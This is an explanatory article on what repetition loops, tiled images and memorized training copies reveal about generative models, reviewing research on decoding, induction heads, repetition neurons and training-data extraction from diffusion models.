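# Repetition and copying as clues to what generative models represent

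## What can a repeated output tell us about a generative model?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or video after training on a large collection of examples. Sometimes it repeats a sentence many times, fills a picture with copies of one object, or produces an output that matches a training example almost exactly. Users and researchers often read these repetitions as clues to what the network has learned about the things it describes or depicts. Some are good clues, but others have more to do with a sampling setting or an image size than with anything the network represents, and readers can rarely tell the two kinds apart from the output alone.

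In the summer of 2025, a programmer left Google's Gemini model to debug a compiler unattended. The model failed more than twenty times, and the messages in its log became steadily more abject. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* reports that it ended by printing "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records similar reports from other users between June and early August. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead for Google's AI, called the behavior an "annoying infinite looping bug".

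Generated images can also contain repetition. In *ScaleCrafter*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on images of 512 by 512 pixels, to generate images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The same object appeared too many times, although each copy looked reasonable on its own.

In the last case, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a near-perfect copy of a real portrait photograph of her from the training set (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, 2023). The distance between the two pictures was 0.031 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

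Repeated outputs may mean that Gemini had no representation of how to fix the bug, that Stable Diffusion has no representation of how many objects belong in a scene, or that image generators store old pictures instead of learning what faces look like. But each of these conclusions needs an argument that starts from how the models work.

### How the models generate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model produces one token, appends it to the text, and takes the lengthened text as input for the next. At each step the network gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

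pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 they have 69% and 31%, and at T = 0.1 about 98% and 2%. Greedy decoding is the limit T = 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, so no random draw can interrupt a repeating sequence. Loops are still not inevitable, because each round makes the input longer, and the network has to keep ranking the same token highest despite the change.

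Most current language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value from the vector that represents each token. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and passes the token a weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where D is the length of a query. In an autoregressive language model, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. A head that places nearly all its weight on one earlier token lets the network copy directly from that token, and induction heads do this to continue a sequence that has already occurred. Attention alone ignores order, so designers add information about position, often with rotary position embedding (RoPE),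 which rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Diffusion models generate most of the pictures discussed here. During training, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, the program mixes a clean image x with random noise ε to get √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where a runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (only noise). The network predicts the noise from this mixture, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step, while an encoded version of the prompt guides the result. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture. All parts of the picture form together, so when an object is tiled across it, no single instance is the original from which the others were copied.

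### Representations, world models and shortcuts

A representation is the pattern of internal activity or weights that a network uses to encode some feature of its data. Researchers commonly look for one by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's internal activity.

"World model" is a more demanding term. It means an internal representation of how things are and how they change that supports correct predictions in cases unlike the training examples. The survey *World Models* (2026) emphasizes predicting how an environment evolves and how an agent's actions affect it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, leave actions aside and set conditions only on the state. Some simple function, such as a linear one, must map the network's internal activity onto the state of the world. For the model to count as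 learned, no equally simple function may do the same from the raw input, since the state could then be read just as easily from the data. They also do not infer a world model from good performance, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to call that table a model of the game.

The definition is harder to apply to video generators. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a world model into observation, state and dynamics, and points out that most video models keep no separate state and use the record of past frames instead. One flawed clip will not show whether such a network computes something like a state from those frames each time, because that is a question about its internals.

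A shortcut is a learned rule that works on the training distribution but does not track the feature of interest. If every cow in a photo collection stands on grass, a classifier can score perfectly by detecting grass, but it will fail on a photo of a cow on a beach. Copying is an obvious candidate for a shortcut in a language model. In text full of tables, forms and refrains, the rule "continue as this phrase continued last time" predicts many tokens correctly without any information about the subject. But a network that uses this rule may also represent the subject well, so an instance of copying does not show that the network lacks such a representation.

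### Where a copy comes from

A model can copy its own earlier output, the prompt, or its training data. In a language model, the prompt and the output form one continuous text, and copying from one easily turns into copying from the other. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). The model was given a competition problem about pairs of letters set "in alphabetical order" to form words. It restated that condition in different words, broke off, restated it again, and finally got stuck repeating a sentence saying that the word is the same as the pair sorted. The content came from the prompt, but in the last few hundred words the model seems to be copying itself.

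Showing that a model has copied its training data requires searching that data for matches, but a close match is not always a copy. Nasr and colleagues trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and at first counted any output within a distance of 0.05 of a training picture as a copy. Nearly all of these outputs showed blue sky or green landscape. One such output was 0.06 from its nearest training picture but about as close to many others. A true copy was 0.07 from its source, while almost every other training picture was more than 0.2 away. They therefore switched to a relative measure, which compared the distance to the nearest picture with the distances to the 50 nearest, and found 1,280 copied images.

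Researchers used repetition to detect copying in Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures from each of 350,000 captions, with different noise every time, and flagged a caption when at least ten of its pictures were nearly identical. They found 94 training images this way that met their strict distance criterion. Newer models may copy less. In *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), only 39 of 500 prompts known for triggering copies still passed the similarity threshold on Stable Diffusion 3. However, earlier researchers had picked those prompts for older versions, so the low count does not show that the newer model has memorized little.

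### How to count a loop

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. The Gemini log would easily meet this threshold. It repeats "I am a disgrace" 86 times, and at roughly five tokens a sentence, six repetitions make a 30-token sequence. Counting overlaps, that sequence occurs 81 times.

The measured looping rate depends heavily on the threshold. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed the rule to 10 tokens occurring 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, rose from 4% to 49%. They read the extra responses and found that the repetition was harmless in nearly all of them. One solution, for example, needed the same algebraic expression many times. Small changes to the strict rule made little difference.

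Other papers guard against false alarms differently. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) needs only three occurrences of a 10-token sequence within 100 tokens, but they must be evenly spaced and follow at least 50 tokens of normal text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) separates tight token cycles from numbered lists that collapse. *LoopGuard* (2026) measures how well the text compresses, since repetitive text compresses more, and also requires the output to have a small vocabulary and run nearly to the length limit.

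None of these rules is designed to catch a model that repeats an idea in different words. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) grouped the sentences of a looping response by the network's internal activity and found that the groups began to cycle before the wording did. Looping rates also depend on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, looped on roughly 5 to 7% of the paper's 700 test problems, which were chosen to provoke loops, but on none of the problems from a hard mathematics contest.

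Good output often repeats too. Songs have choruses, contracts reuse clauses, test code is largely near-identical blocks, and a picture of a brick wall should show similar bricks many times. Duan and colleagues' tasks include long division, and the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever. A repetition is an artifact, or visible flaw, only if the training data gives no reason to expect it there.

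### Four rival explanations

A repeated output can have at least four causes. The training data may already contain the repetition. The learned function may assign bad probabilities even though the data were fine. The architecture may produce the repetition because of how it handles position or distance. Or the sampling method may cause it, as when greedy decoding always picks a token that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

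We can separate the possible causes of repetition by changing one and holding the others fixed. Stable Diffusion's convolution filters compute each point of the picture from a small patch around it. He et al. spread these filters over a wider area without changing any of the model's weights. The number of objects came out right, though the background was noisy, which suggests that the architecture caused the repetition. In *UltraImage*, Zhao, Yan et al. (2025) found similar tiling in the newer models Flux and Qwen-Image and traced it to position encoding, which is also part of the architecture.

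Looping in language models has more than one cause. Pipis and colleagues found that models loop less as temperature rises, so sampling clearly plays a part. But under the same greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher whose outputs it learned from, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would not loop more than the teacher, so greedy decoding here exposes an error in the learned function.

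Nobody outside Google can run such comparisons on Gemini. PC Gamer suggests that the model may have trained on complaints from frustrated programmers. That might well explain the self-insulting language, but not why the sentence appeared 86 times.

### When an artifact counts as evidence

An artifact is evidence for a claim about representation only if it is much likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Strictly speaking any difference shifts belief a little, but nobody knows these probabilities well enough to lean on a small one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

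odds after = odds before × P(artifact | claim true) / P(artifact | claim false)

As an invented example, suppose that half of all models lack some feature, and that an artifact appears in 80% of the models that lack it and 60% of those that have it. Seeing the artifact raises the probability that a given model lacks the feature only from 50% to 57%. If the artifact instead appears in 5% of the models that have the feature, the probability rises to 94%. But if one in ten models lacks the feature to begin with, the same 80% and 5% rates raise the probability only to 64%.

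Researchers have measured these probabilities in one area of the field. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, so each picture was in the training data of some models but not others. They then checked which group's typical error on a picture better fitted a new model's error. The method identified over 70% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, a ratio of about 70 to 1. It works because the researchers knew which models had trained on which pictures. For a claim like "this network has no world model", researchers seldom have a comparison group of networks known to have or lack one, so the probability of the artifact when the claim is false is usually a guess.

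Stable Diffusion, trained at 512 pixels, can tile an image with repeated objects when it generates at 1024. Making its filters cover a wider area corrects the number of objects without new training, so whatever the model encodes about layout was already in its weights. A network can evidently have a feature and still tile at a size it wasn't trained on, which makes such tiling poor evidence that the feature is missing. Tiling at 512 pixels would be stronger evidence.

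The Lotz portrait is overwhelming evidence that the network stores that picture, since a match this close is very hard to get any other way. But it is weak evidence that the network lacks a general representation of faces. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the same model produced a recognisable portrait at a distance of more than 0.3 from every training picture.

Gemini's 86 repetitions are far from independent, so each one should not count as a fresh piece of evidence. In an open model that Duan and colleagues examined, uncertainty about the next token fell towards zero as soon as a loop began. If Gemini behaves similarly, the fortieth "I am a disgrace" was close to certain given the thirty-nine before it, whatever the network represents about compilers. If the repetitions were treated as independent, and each favoured the claim that the model had no idea how to fix the bug by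 only 4 to 3, the combined odds would exceed fifty billion to one. The twenty-odd failed repairs are better evidence of whether the model knew how to fix it.

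## Does looping text come from the training data, the network or the sampling?

Looping is the most visible form of neural text degeneration, a term for model output that is bland, incoherent or repetitive. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues measured looping in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They gave the model the openings of web documents, generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens, and counted a continuation as looping if it ended with a phrase that appeared at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding looped in 74% of cases. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and returns the most probable one, looped in 29%. Only 0.28% of human-written texts met the same criterion.

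Holtzman and colleagues blamed the loops on the search for probable text. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token was about 8% for human texts and about 67% for texts produced by greedy decoding. They argued that people avoid stating the obvious, so a text made of the most predictable words is not what a person would write. When they drew tokens at random from the model's full distribution, only 0.22% of texts looped, but the text was often incoherent. As a compromise, they proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, 0.36% of texts looped.

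Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, instead blamed the training objective, which is normally to maximize the probability of each actual next token. They found that even after human-written text, the model's top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word did so only 49% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfect model could also show one. If one particular earlier word has a 50% chance of coming next and thousands of new words share the rest, a perfect model would rank the earlier word first every time, although it is right only half the time.

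Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the tokens c that already occur in the text and are not the correct next token, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Models trained this way repeated themselves less, even under greedy decoding. But the penalty would reduce repetition whatever its cause, so this result does not show that the usual objective caused the problem.

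### Repetition in the training data

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, traced loops to language itself. They simplified a language model to a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it. The inflow of a word w is the sum of its probabilities after every possible predecessor v:

inflow(w) = Σᵥ P(w | v)

Each term comes from a different distribution, so the sum can be far larger than 1. Text can easily return to a word with high inflow from almost anywhere, and each time it may follow the same path again. Under greedy decoding, a chain like this must loop unless the text ends, because every word has exactly one successor and the vocabulary is finite. Some word must eventually repeat, and the same sequence then follows it again.

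A transformer reads the whole text, not just the last word, so this argument does not directly apply to it. Fu and colleagues extended their result by assuming that the extra context shifts the word probabilities by small random amounts that average to zero. Later measurements of loops found that each repetition tends to shift the probabilities in the same direction, which contradicts that assumption.

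In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the role of training data. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by how many of their word pairs were repeats, cut each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training text. But the sorted parts may also differ in other ways, such as subject, since a list of sports results repeats more than an essay does.

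In another experiment, the researchers left the training texts unchanged but hid repeated phrases from the model's attention mechanism with a probability of 60% while it trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The share of repeated word pairs in the model's greedy output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of random words lowered it only to 38%. Hiding repeated phrases also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 22.0 to 28.3, so copying from context evidently helps with ordinary prediction.

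Li and colleagues count this result in favour of the data explanation, but the repeated words were still in the texts, and the model still had to predict them. The experiment changed whether the network could learn to use an earlier occurrence of a word to predict a later one. This is good evidence that loops depend on learned copying, but it does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the network.

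Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies worked because they happened to penalize repeated words. The evidence is good for Fu and colleagues' remedy, which merges high-inflow word pairs into single vocabulary entries. It lowered repetition from 47% to 42% in this setting. Merging only the pairs that repeat within a text lowered it to 44%, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 52%. The evidence is more mixed for ScaleGrad, a training method that discourages words already present in the context. It lowered repetition to 12%, or to 18% when applied only to repeated words. Applying it to an equally large random selection still lowered repetition to 23%, so most of the benefit did not depend on targeting repetition.

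"Repetitive training data" can also mean two different things. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied documents that recur many times during training. They tested copying with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times. When repeated documents made up 3% of the training data, the worst-affected model copied only as well as one a third of its size, although its general predictions matched those of a model only about 1.15 times smaller. The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where they suspect that memorizing the documents uses up much of the network's capacity.

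Repetition within a single text has the opposite effect. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied how often word pairs recurred. Induction heads, which do the copying, formed only when the pairs recurred often and reliably enough. When the second word followed a repeated first word only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often the first word recurred. If loops depend on copying, duplicate documents might make loops rarer, though neither paper tested this.

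### How a loop strengthens itself

Human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence immediately. This happens about 0.02% of the time in Wikitext-103, yet models trained on it often repeat sentences this way under greedy decoding. Such repetition is so rare in the training data that the models are very unlikely to be imitating it.

To study how these repeats take hold, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. With one earlier copy in the context, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, but even strings of random tokens became more probable as they were repeated. Since this happens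 even to text that has no subject, a long loop reveals very little about how well the network represents the subject of the text.

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated the measurement on eleven newer models with up to 200 copies. By the end, the odds in favour of the typical repeating token were roughly 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and tens of millions to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

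These rising probabilities explain why greedy decoding gets stuck:

1. Greedy decoding picks probable tokens, so the sentence it has just written usually has a high probability, which makes it a strong candidate for repetition.
2. Suppose the opening word of that sentence then has a narrow lead, with 30% against 28% for the best alternative. Greedy decoding takes it.
3. The next token now has a precedent, because the same words preceded it last time. Its probability rises, and greedy decoding is likely to take it too.
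4. When the copy is complete, the next one has two precedents, and the leads are usually wider.

Greedy decoding leaves a loop only if some other token becomes more probable than the repeating one, and each repetition makes that harder. Random sampling can escape much more easily at the start. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a 70% chance of recurring, sampling repeats the whole sentence only about 3% of the time, while greedy decoding always repeats it.

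*LoopGuard* provides evidence that the earlier copies sustain the loop. During a loop, some attention heads attend mostly to the recent, repetitive stretch of text. With RoPE, attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions, so text that repeats at a fixed interval produces nearly the same scores each round. The method detects this state and deletes the repetitive stretch from the cache of earlier keys and values. On prompts designed to cause loops, it reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points under greedy decoding. The model's weights and the decoding rule stayed the same, so the repeated text in the context must have sustained much of the looping.

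Training can also remove self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that pushed the probability of each copy towards half that of the one before. Afterwards the probability fell with each copy, and the model predicted real text slightly better. Evidently, neither good language modelling nor the transformer architecture requires self-reinforcement.

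But self-reinforcement does not explain all of the repetition. The fine-tuning halved the share of repeated four-word sequences, from 44% to 22%, which is still twenty times the human rate. ScaleGrad, which leaves self-reinforcement in place, reached 23% in the same comparison. The fine-tuning had a clearer advantage on whole sentences, leaving 2.9% repeated against ScaleGrad's 5.2%. In Li and colleagues' setup, it reduced repeated four-word sequences only from 33% to 28%.

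### Different networks trained on the same text

If training data settled the matter, networks trained on the same text should repeat themselves in the same way. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, checked this with a very simple procedure on 17 existing models. The program gives a model two random tokens, takes its top prediction, drops the older token, and continues with the new pair:

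xₜ₊₁ = argmaxₓ p(x | xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Some sequences end with the model predicting the same token, such as a line break, over and over. The fixed-point fraction is the share of 96 random starts that end this way.

Pythia-410M, a transformer, had a fraction of 0.458, while Mamba-370M, a model of similar size without attention, had 0.010. Both were trained on The Pile, a large public text collection. Attention alone does not explain the difference, because GPT-Neo-125M, another transformer trained on The Pile, had a fraction of 0.052, while the similarly sized Pythia-160M had 0.432.

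The networks differed less in where the sequences went. In the largest GPT-Neo model, 59% of sequences ended on a line break, compared with 45% in Pythia-410M. But GPT-Neo rarely predicted another line break after the first, so its fraction was only 0.036. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the sequences reach, and something about the network determines whether they stay there.

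The fraction counts only cycles that consist of a single token, so a low fraction does not mean that a network avoids loops. Every sequence must eventually cycle if it runs long enough, because there are finitely many token pairs and the procedure involves no randomness.

Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on The Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The fraction was 0.427 for that version, hardly different from 0.458 for the original. This is weak evidence against the data explanation, because the cleaned collection was smaller and the model went through it about one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition. Removing duplicate documents also leaves the repeated words within each document, which the experiments on copying point to.

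Inflow explained the end tokens poorly in this census. Compared with tokens of similar frequency, they typically had below-average inflow. Of the 13 end tokens that Vera Zúñiga could check, 12 were in the top tenth for inflow, as the theory predicts, but common words tend to have high inflow simply because they are common.

The census is observational, as Vera Zúñiga stresses. The models also differ in tokenizer, data order and training settings, and any of these might explain the gap. The result holds only for very short, unprompted inputs. With a window of 16 tokens instead of two, the fraction fell to zero in four of six models, and a nine-token prompt was enough to move it across most of its range. Nobody has yet shown that the fraction predicts loops in ordinary text. The comparison shows that corpus and model size alone do not determine the fraction, but it does not explain why a chatbot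 repeats a paragraph.

### When sampling frees a model from a loop

Holtzman and colleagues' results suggest that random sampling almost eliminates looping. Chen and Wang studied what happens once a loop has started. The probability that the loop repeats once more is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a loop is ten tokens long and each token has a 95% chance of being sampled, ordinary sampling completes the next copy about 60% of the time and the next ten copies about 0.6% of the time.

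Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, a token with a probability of 95% exceeds the threshold by itself, so the program discards every alternative and the chance of repeating rises to 100%. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. In their eleven models, top-p sampling at 0.9 kept between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages locked through the last ten copies they measured. Sampling from the full distribution locked none. Fu and colleagues argued in 2020 that cutting off improbable tokens would not stop repetition and could make it worse.

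Top-p sampling can therefore make loops rare in ordinary prose but still hard to escape once they start. How often loops occur also depends on the type of text. With its recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its responses to prose prompts but in 21% of its responses to prompts for structured output such as tables, logs and JSON.

Under the recommended settings, 59 of 360 structured responses from Qwen3-4B looped until they reached the length limit. When Chen and Wang kept the temperature at 0.6 but stopped discarding tokens, 53 did, so locking is not the main reason these loops last. At temperature 1, where the program draws from the network's probabilities without altering them, 24 responses looped, and the sampling rule cannot have caused those loops. Llama-3.1-8B had no such loops at temperature 1, but it also produced far fewer of the requested items than under its usual settings.

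Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Their success depends on whether the penalty can keep growing. Subtracting a fixed 1 from a token's score raises the probability at which top-p sampling locks onto that token from 90% to about 96%, but in many loops the repeated tokens soon pass that threshold too. In ten of the eleven models, this fixed penalty left at least 77% of the passages locked. A penalty that grew with every occurrence in the full text left none locked by the end. When the program counted only occurrences in the last 64 tokens, the penalty could not grow enough, and most passages in those ten models stayed locked.

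DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is a popular penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the matching passage. It restarts the match at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. This weakens the penalty in structured text, where those characters are common. Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. With six tokens between colons, 61% of the passages that had locked under top-p sampling stayed locked under DRY, but with eight tokens only 0.2% did. When they used semicolons, which don't restart the match, none stayed locked.

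They then added a penalty based on how many times a continuation has already occurred, which does not reset at these characters. Across 1,800 structured responses from five models, the number of loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 under DRY to zero. Neither version distinguishes useful repetition from useless repetition. Success on requests to repeat text word for word fell from over 90% to about 10%. DRY also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. A successful penalty is a practical fix, but it acts on the output text and would suppress a loop whatever its origin.

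### What the evidence can exclude

Sampling cannot be the only cause of looping, since Qwen3-4B looped even when text was sampled from its unmodified probabilities. Models also cannot simply be reproducing whole-sentence repetition from their training text, because it rarely occurs there. The best-supported account is that a network learns to copy from its context by training on text with repeated words and phrases, and then copies whole sentences in the same way. The decoding method affects how often loops start and whether they can end.

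How much the network's design matters is still unknown. Li and colleagues changed the training conditions but worked mainly with one architecture, and Vera Zúñiga compared many networks without controlling for differences in their training. A better test would be to train several architectures on versions of the same corpus with different amounts of repetition inside each document, and compare their loops at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens from sampling. Until then, a loop is fairly good evidence that a model has learned to copy from its context, but not that it lacks knowledge of the subject.

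## Which parts of a language model carry out copying?

Copying in language models depends largely on induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Researchers at Anthropic first described them in 2021, in transformers with two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then studied 34 transformers of many sizes and found induction heads in every type with more than one layer (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

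### How an induction head works

Suppose the text so far is "green tea or green", with one token per word. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "tea":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token's predecessor to that token's vector. The vector for "tea" now carries a kind of tag, "preceded by green", and the vector for "or" carries the tag "preceded by tea".
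2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the last token, the second "green". The query matches the keys of tokens with the tag "preceded by green".
3. Only "tea" has that tag, so it receives most of the attention weight, and the head copies information about "tea" to the end of the text.
4. This information raises the score of "tea" as the next token.

If the model generates "tea", the same circuit next favours "or", then "green", then "tea" again. If nothing counteracted the circuit, the model would repeat "green tea or" indefinitely. Because the rule is the same for any tokens, researchers usually identify induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens.

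The circuit needs two layers because a head computes each attention score from just two vectors. Without the tag, nothing in the vector for "tea" indicates which word came before it. Olsson and colleagues confirmed that one-layer transformers do not form induction heads. They then changed the architecture so that the key at position j could include part of the previous token's key:

new key at j = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

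Training sets s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models also learned to make good use of earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner than usual.

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the input, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared in the same period. Some predictions became worse, however. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

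In small models with only attention layers, ablating the induction heads (switching them off) removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models, so the evidence that induction heads play the same role in those models is mostly correlational.

### Do induction heads drive loops?

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked five chat models to repeat a token a given number of times, from 2 to 512. The models tended to produce too many copies, and the excess grew sharply with the number requested.

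To find the heads responsible, they used activation patching. They ran a network on a text that contained a pattern to copy, and again on a version with the pattern broken. Then they inserted one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much of the correct token's lost score it restored:

influence = (patched score − broken score) / (original score − broken score)

They classed the 2% of heads with the most influence on copying as induction heads and tracked their share of the total influence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose sharply while the model repeated a token, but stayed fairly low on ordinary exam questions. This is weak evidence by itself, because they had selected the heads for their influence on copying and then tested them on a copying task.

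Wang and colleagues also reduced the heads' output by a factor that grew with the length of the response. This stopped the runaway repetition and raised perplexity only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25. It is less clear whether the model repeated the token the right number of times, because the paper's text reports accurate repetition up to 512, but one of its tables gives about 119 copies for a request of 512. The experiment still suggests that induction heads help keep requested repetition going.

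Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested loops that arose without any instruction to repeat. They took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B looped under greedy decoding, and ablated attention heads from the point where each loop began. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads (31 of the model's 1,024 heads) sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. However, ablating random heads also reduced it somewhat, and ablating a larger share of the induction heads brought repetition back.

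In GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, switching off induction heads made the output more repetitive. Switching off the top six raised a score for repeated tokens within short stretches of text by 0.31, while switching off other heads lowered it by 0.02. The increase was largest with about four induction heads switched off.

Both results can be right. Every text in the Llama experiment was already looping, so ablation could only leave the number of loops unchanged or reduce it. The GPT-2 prompts were ordinary text, so repetition could easily increase. The GPT-2 score also counts any token that recurs nearby, whether or not the text is in a loop.

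One of the GPT-2 prompts was "The capital of India is". The intact model's top prediction was "home", and the ablated model's was "India". An induction head would not predict "India" here, because "is" had not occurred earlier in the prompt, so there was no continuation to copy. The ablated model seems to have reused a prominent word from the prompt through some other mechanism.

The most likely explanation is that induction heads sustain established loops but also supply information that ordinary prediction needs. Without that information, the model may predict common or recent words instead. This would also explain why repetition returned in Llama when Doan and colleagues ablated more heads. Researchers could test this directly by ablating the same heads in one model and measuring separately how often loops start and how long they last.

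### Repetition neurons and features

Each transformer layer has a feed-forward network as well as attention heads. This network processes each token's vector separately, and its units are called neurons. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they compared its average activity over the 30 tokens before the first repeat with its average over the next 30.

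A small number of neurons became much more active, and the activity of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop continued. Most were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons' activations to zero from the start of the loop in 100 new texts per model. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings.

The researchers conclude that these neurons cause roughly 30% of the repetition problem, but an ablation can't measure that share exactly. If other parts of the network can compensate for the ablated neurons, the neurons may contribute more than the result suggests. If the researchers chose the best settings on the same texts they used for the estimate, the estimate is too high.

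Increasing the neurons' activity instead made more texts loop. In one example about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence normally, then started copying sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying regardless of what the next word is. Increasing the activity of random neurons also made many texts repetitive, though not as many, which fits the idea that damaging a network can cause repetition.

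Doan and colleagues tested whether these neurons do anything useful. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled sequences, some with a pattern, such as XHXH, and some without, such as ZEWF, and asked it to label a new one. Their five tasks included letter patterns and pairs of words from particular categories. The figures below show how much recall fell in each case, where recall is the share of patterned sequences the model labelled correctly.

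| Ablated components | Fall in recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 2 to 7 |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | 38 to 68 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | 53 to 77 |

Some of this fall reflects a shift towards the other answer, because recall on sequences without a pattern rose by 3 to 38 points when Doan and colleagues ablated the induction heads. But the results still indicate that the components involved in loops also help the model recognize patterns it is supposed to find.

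The middle-layer neurons are a more promising target than the last-layer neurons for reducing repetition in practice. Ablating the middle-layer neurons reduced repetition and changed translation scores by less than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Ablating the last-layer neurons cut repetition by up to 40% but lowered translation scores by 4 to 12 points.

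Doan and colleagues propose that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which produce the copy. They point out that ablating both groups did more damage than ablating either one, with recall falling by over 90% in three of the five tasks. This seems to me to count against a simple chain. If the neurons acted only on signals from these heads, ablating the heads would stop the neurons from contributing, and ablating the neurons too would make no difference. The two groups probably work partly in parallel.

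Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in a network's activity that ideally correspond to one concept each. A sparse autoencoder finds them by learning to rebuild an activity vector x from a small number of directions dᵢ:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

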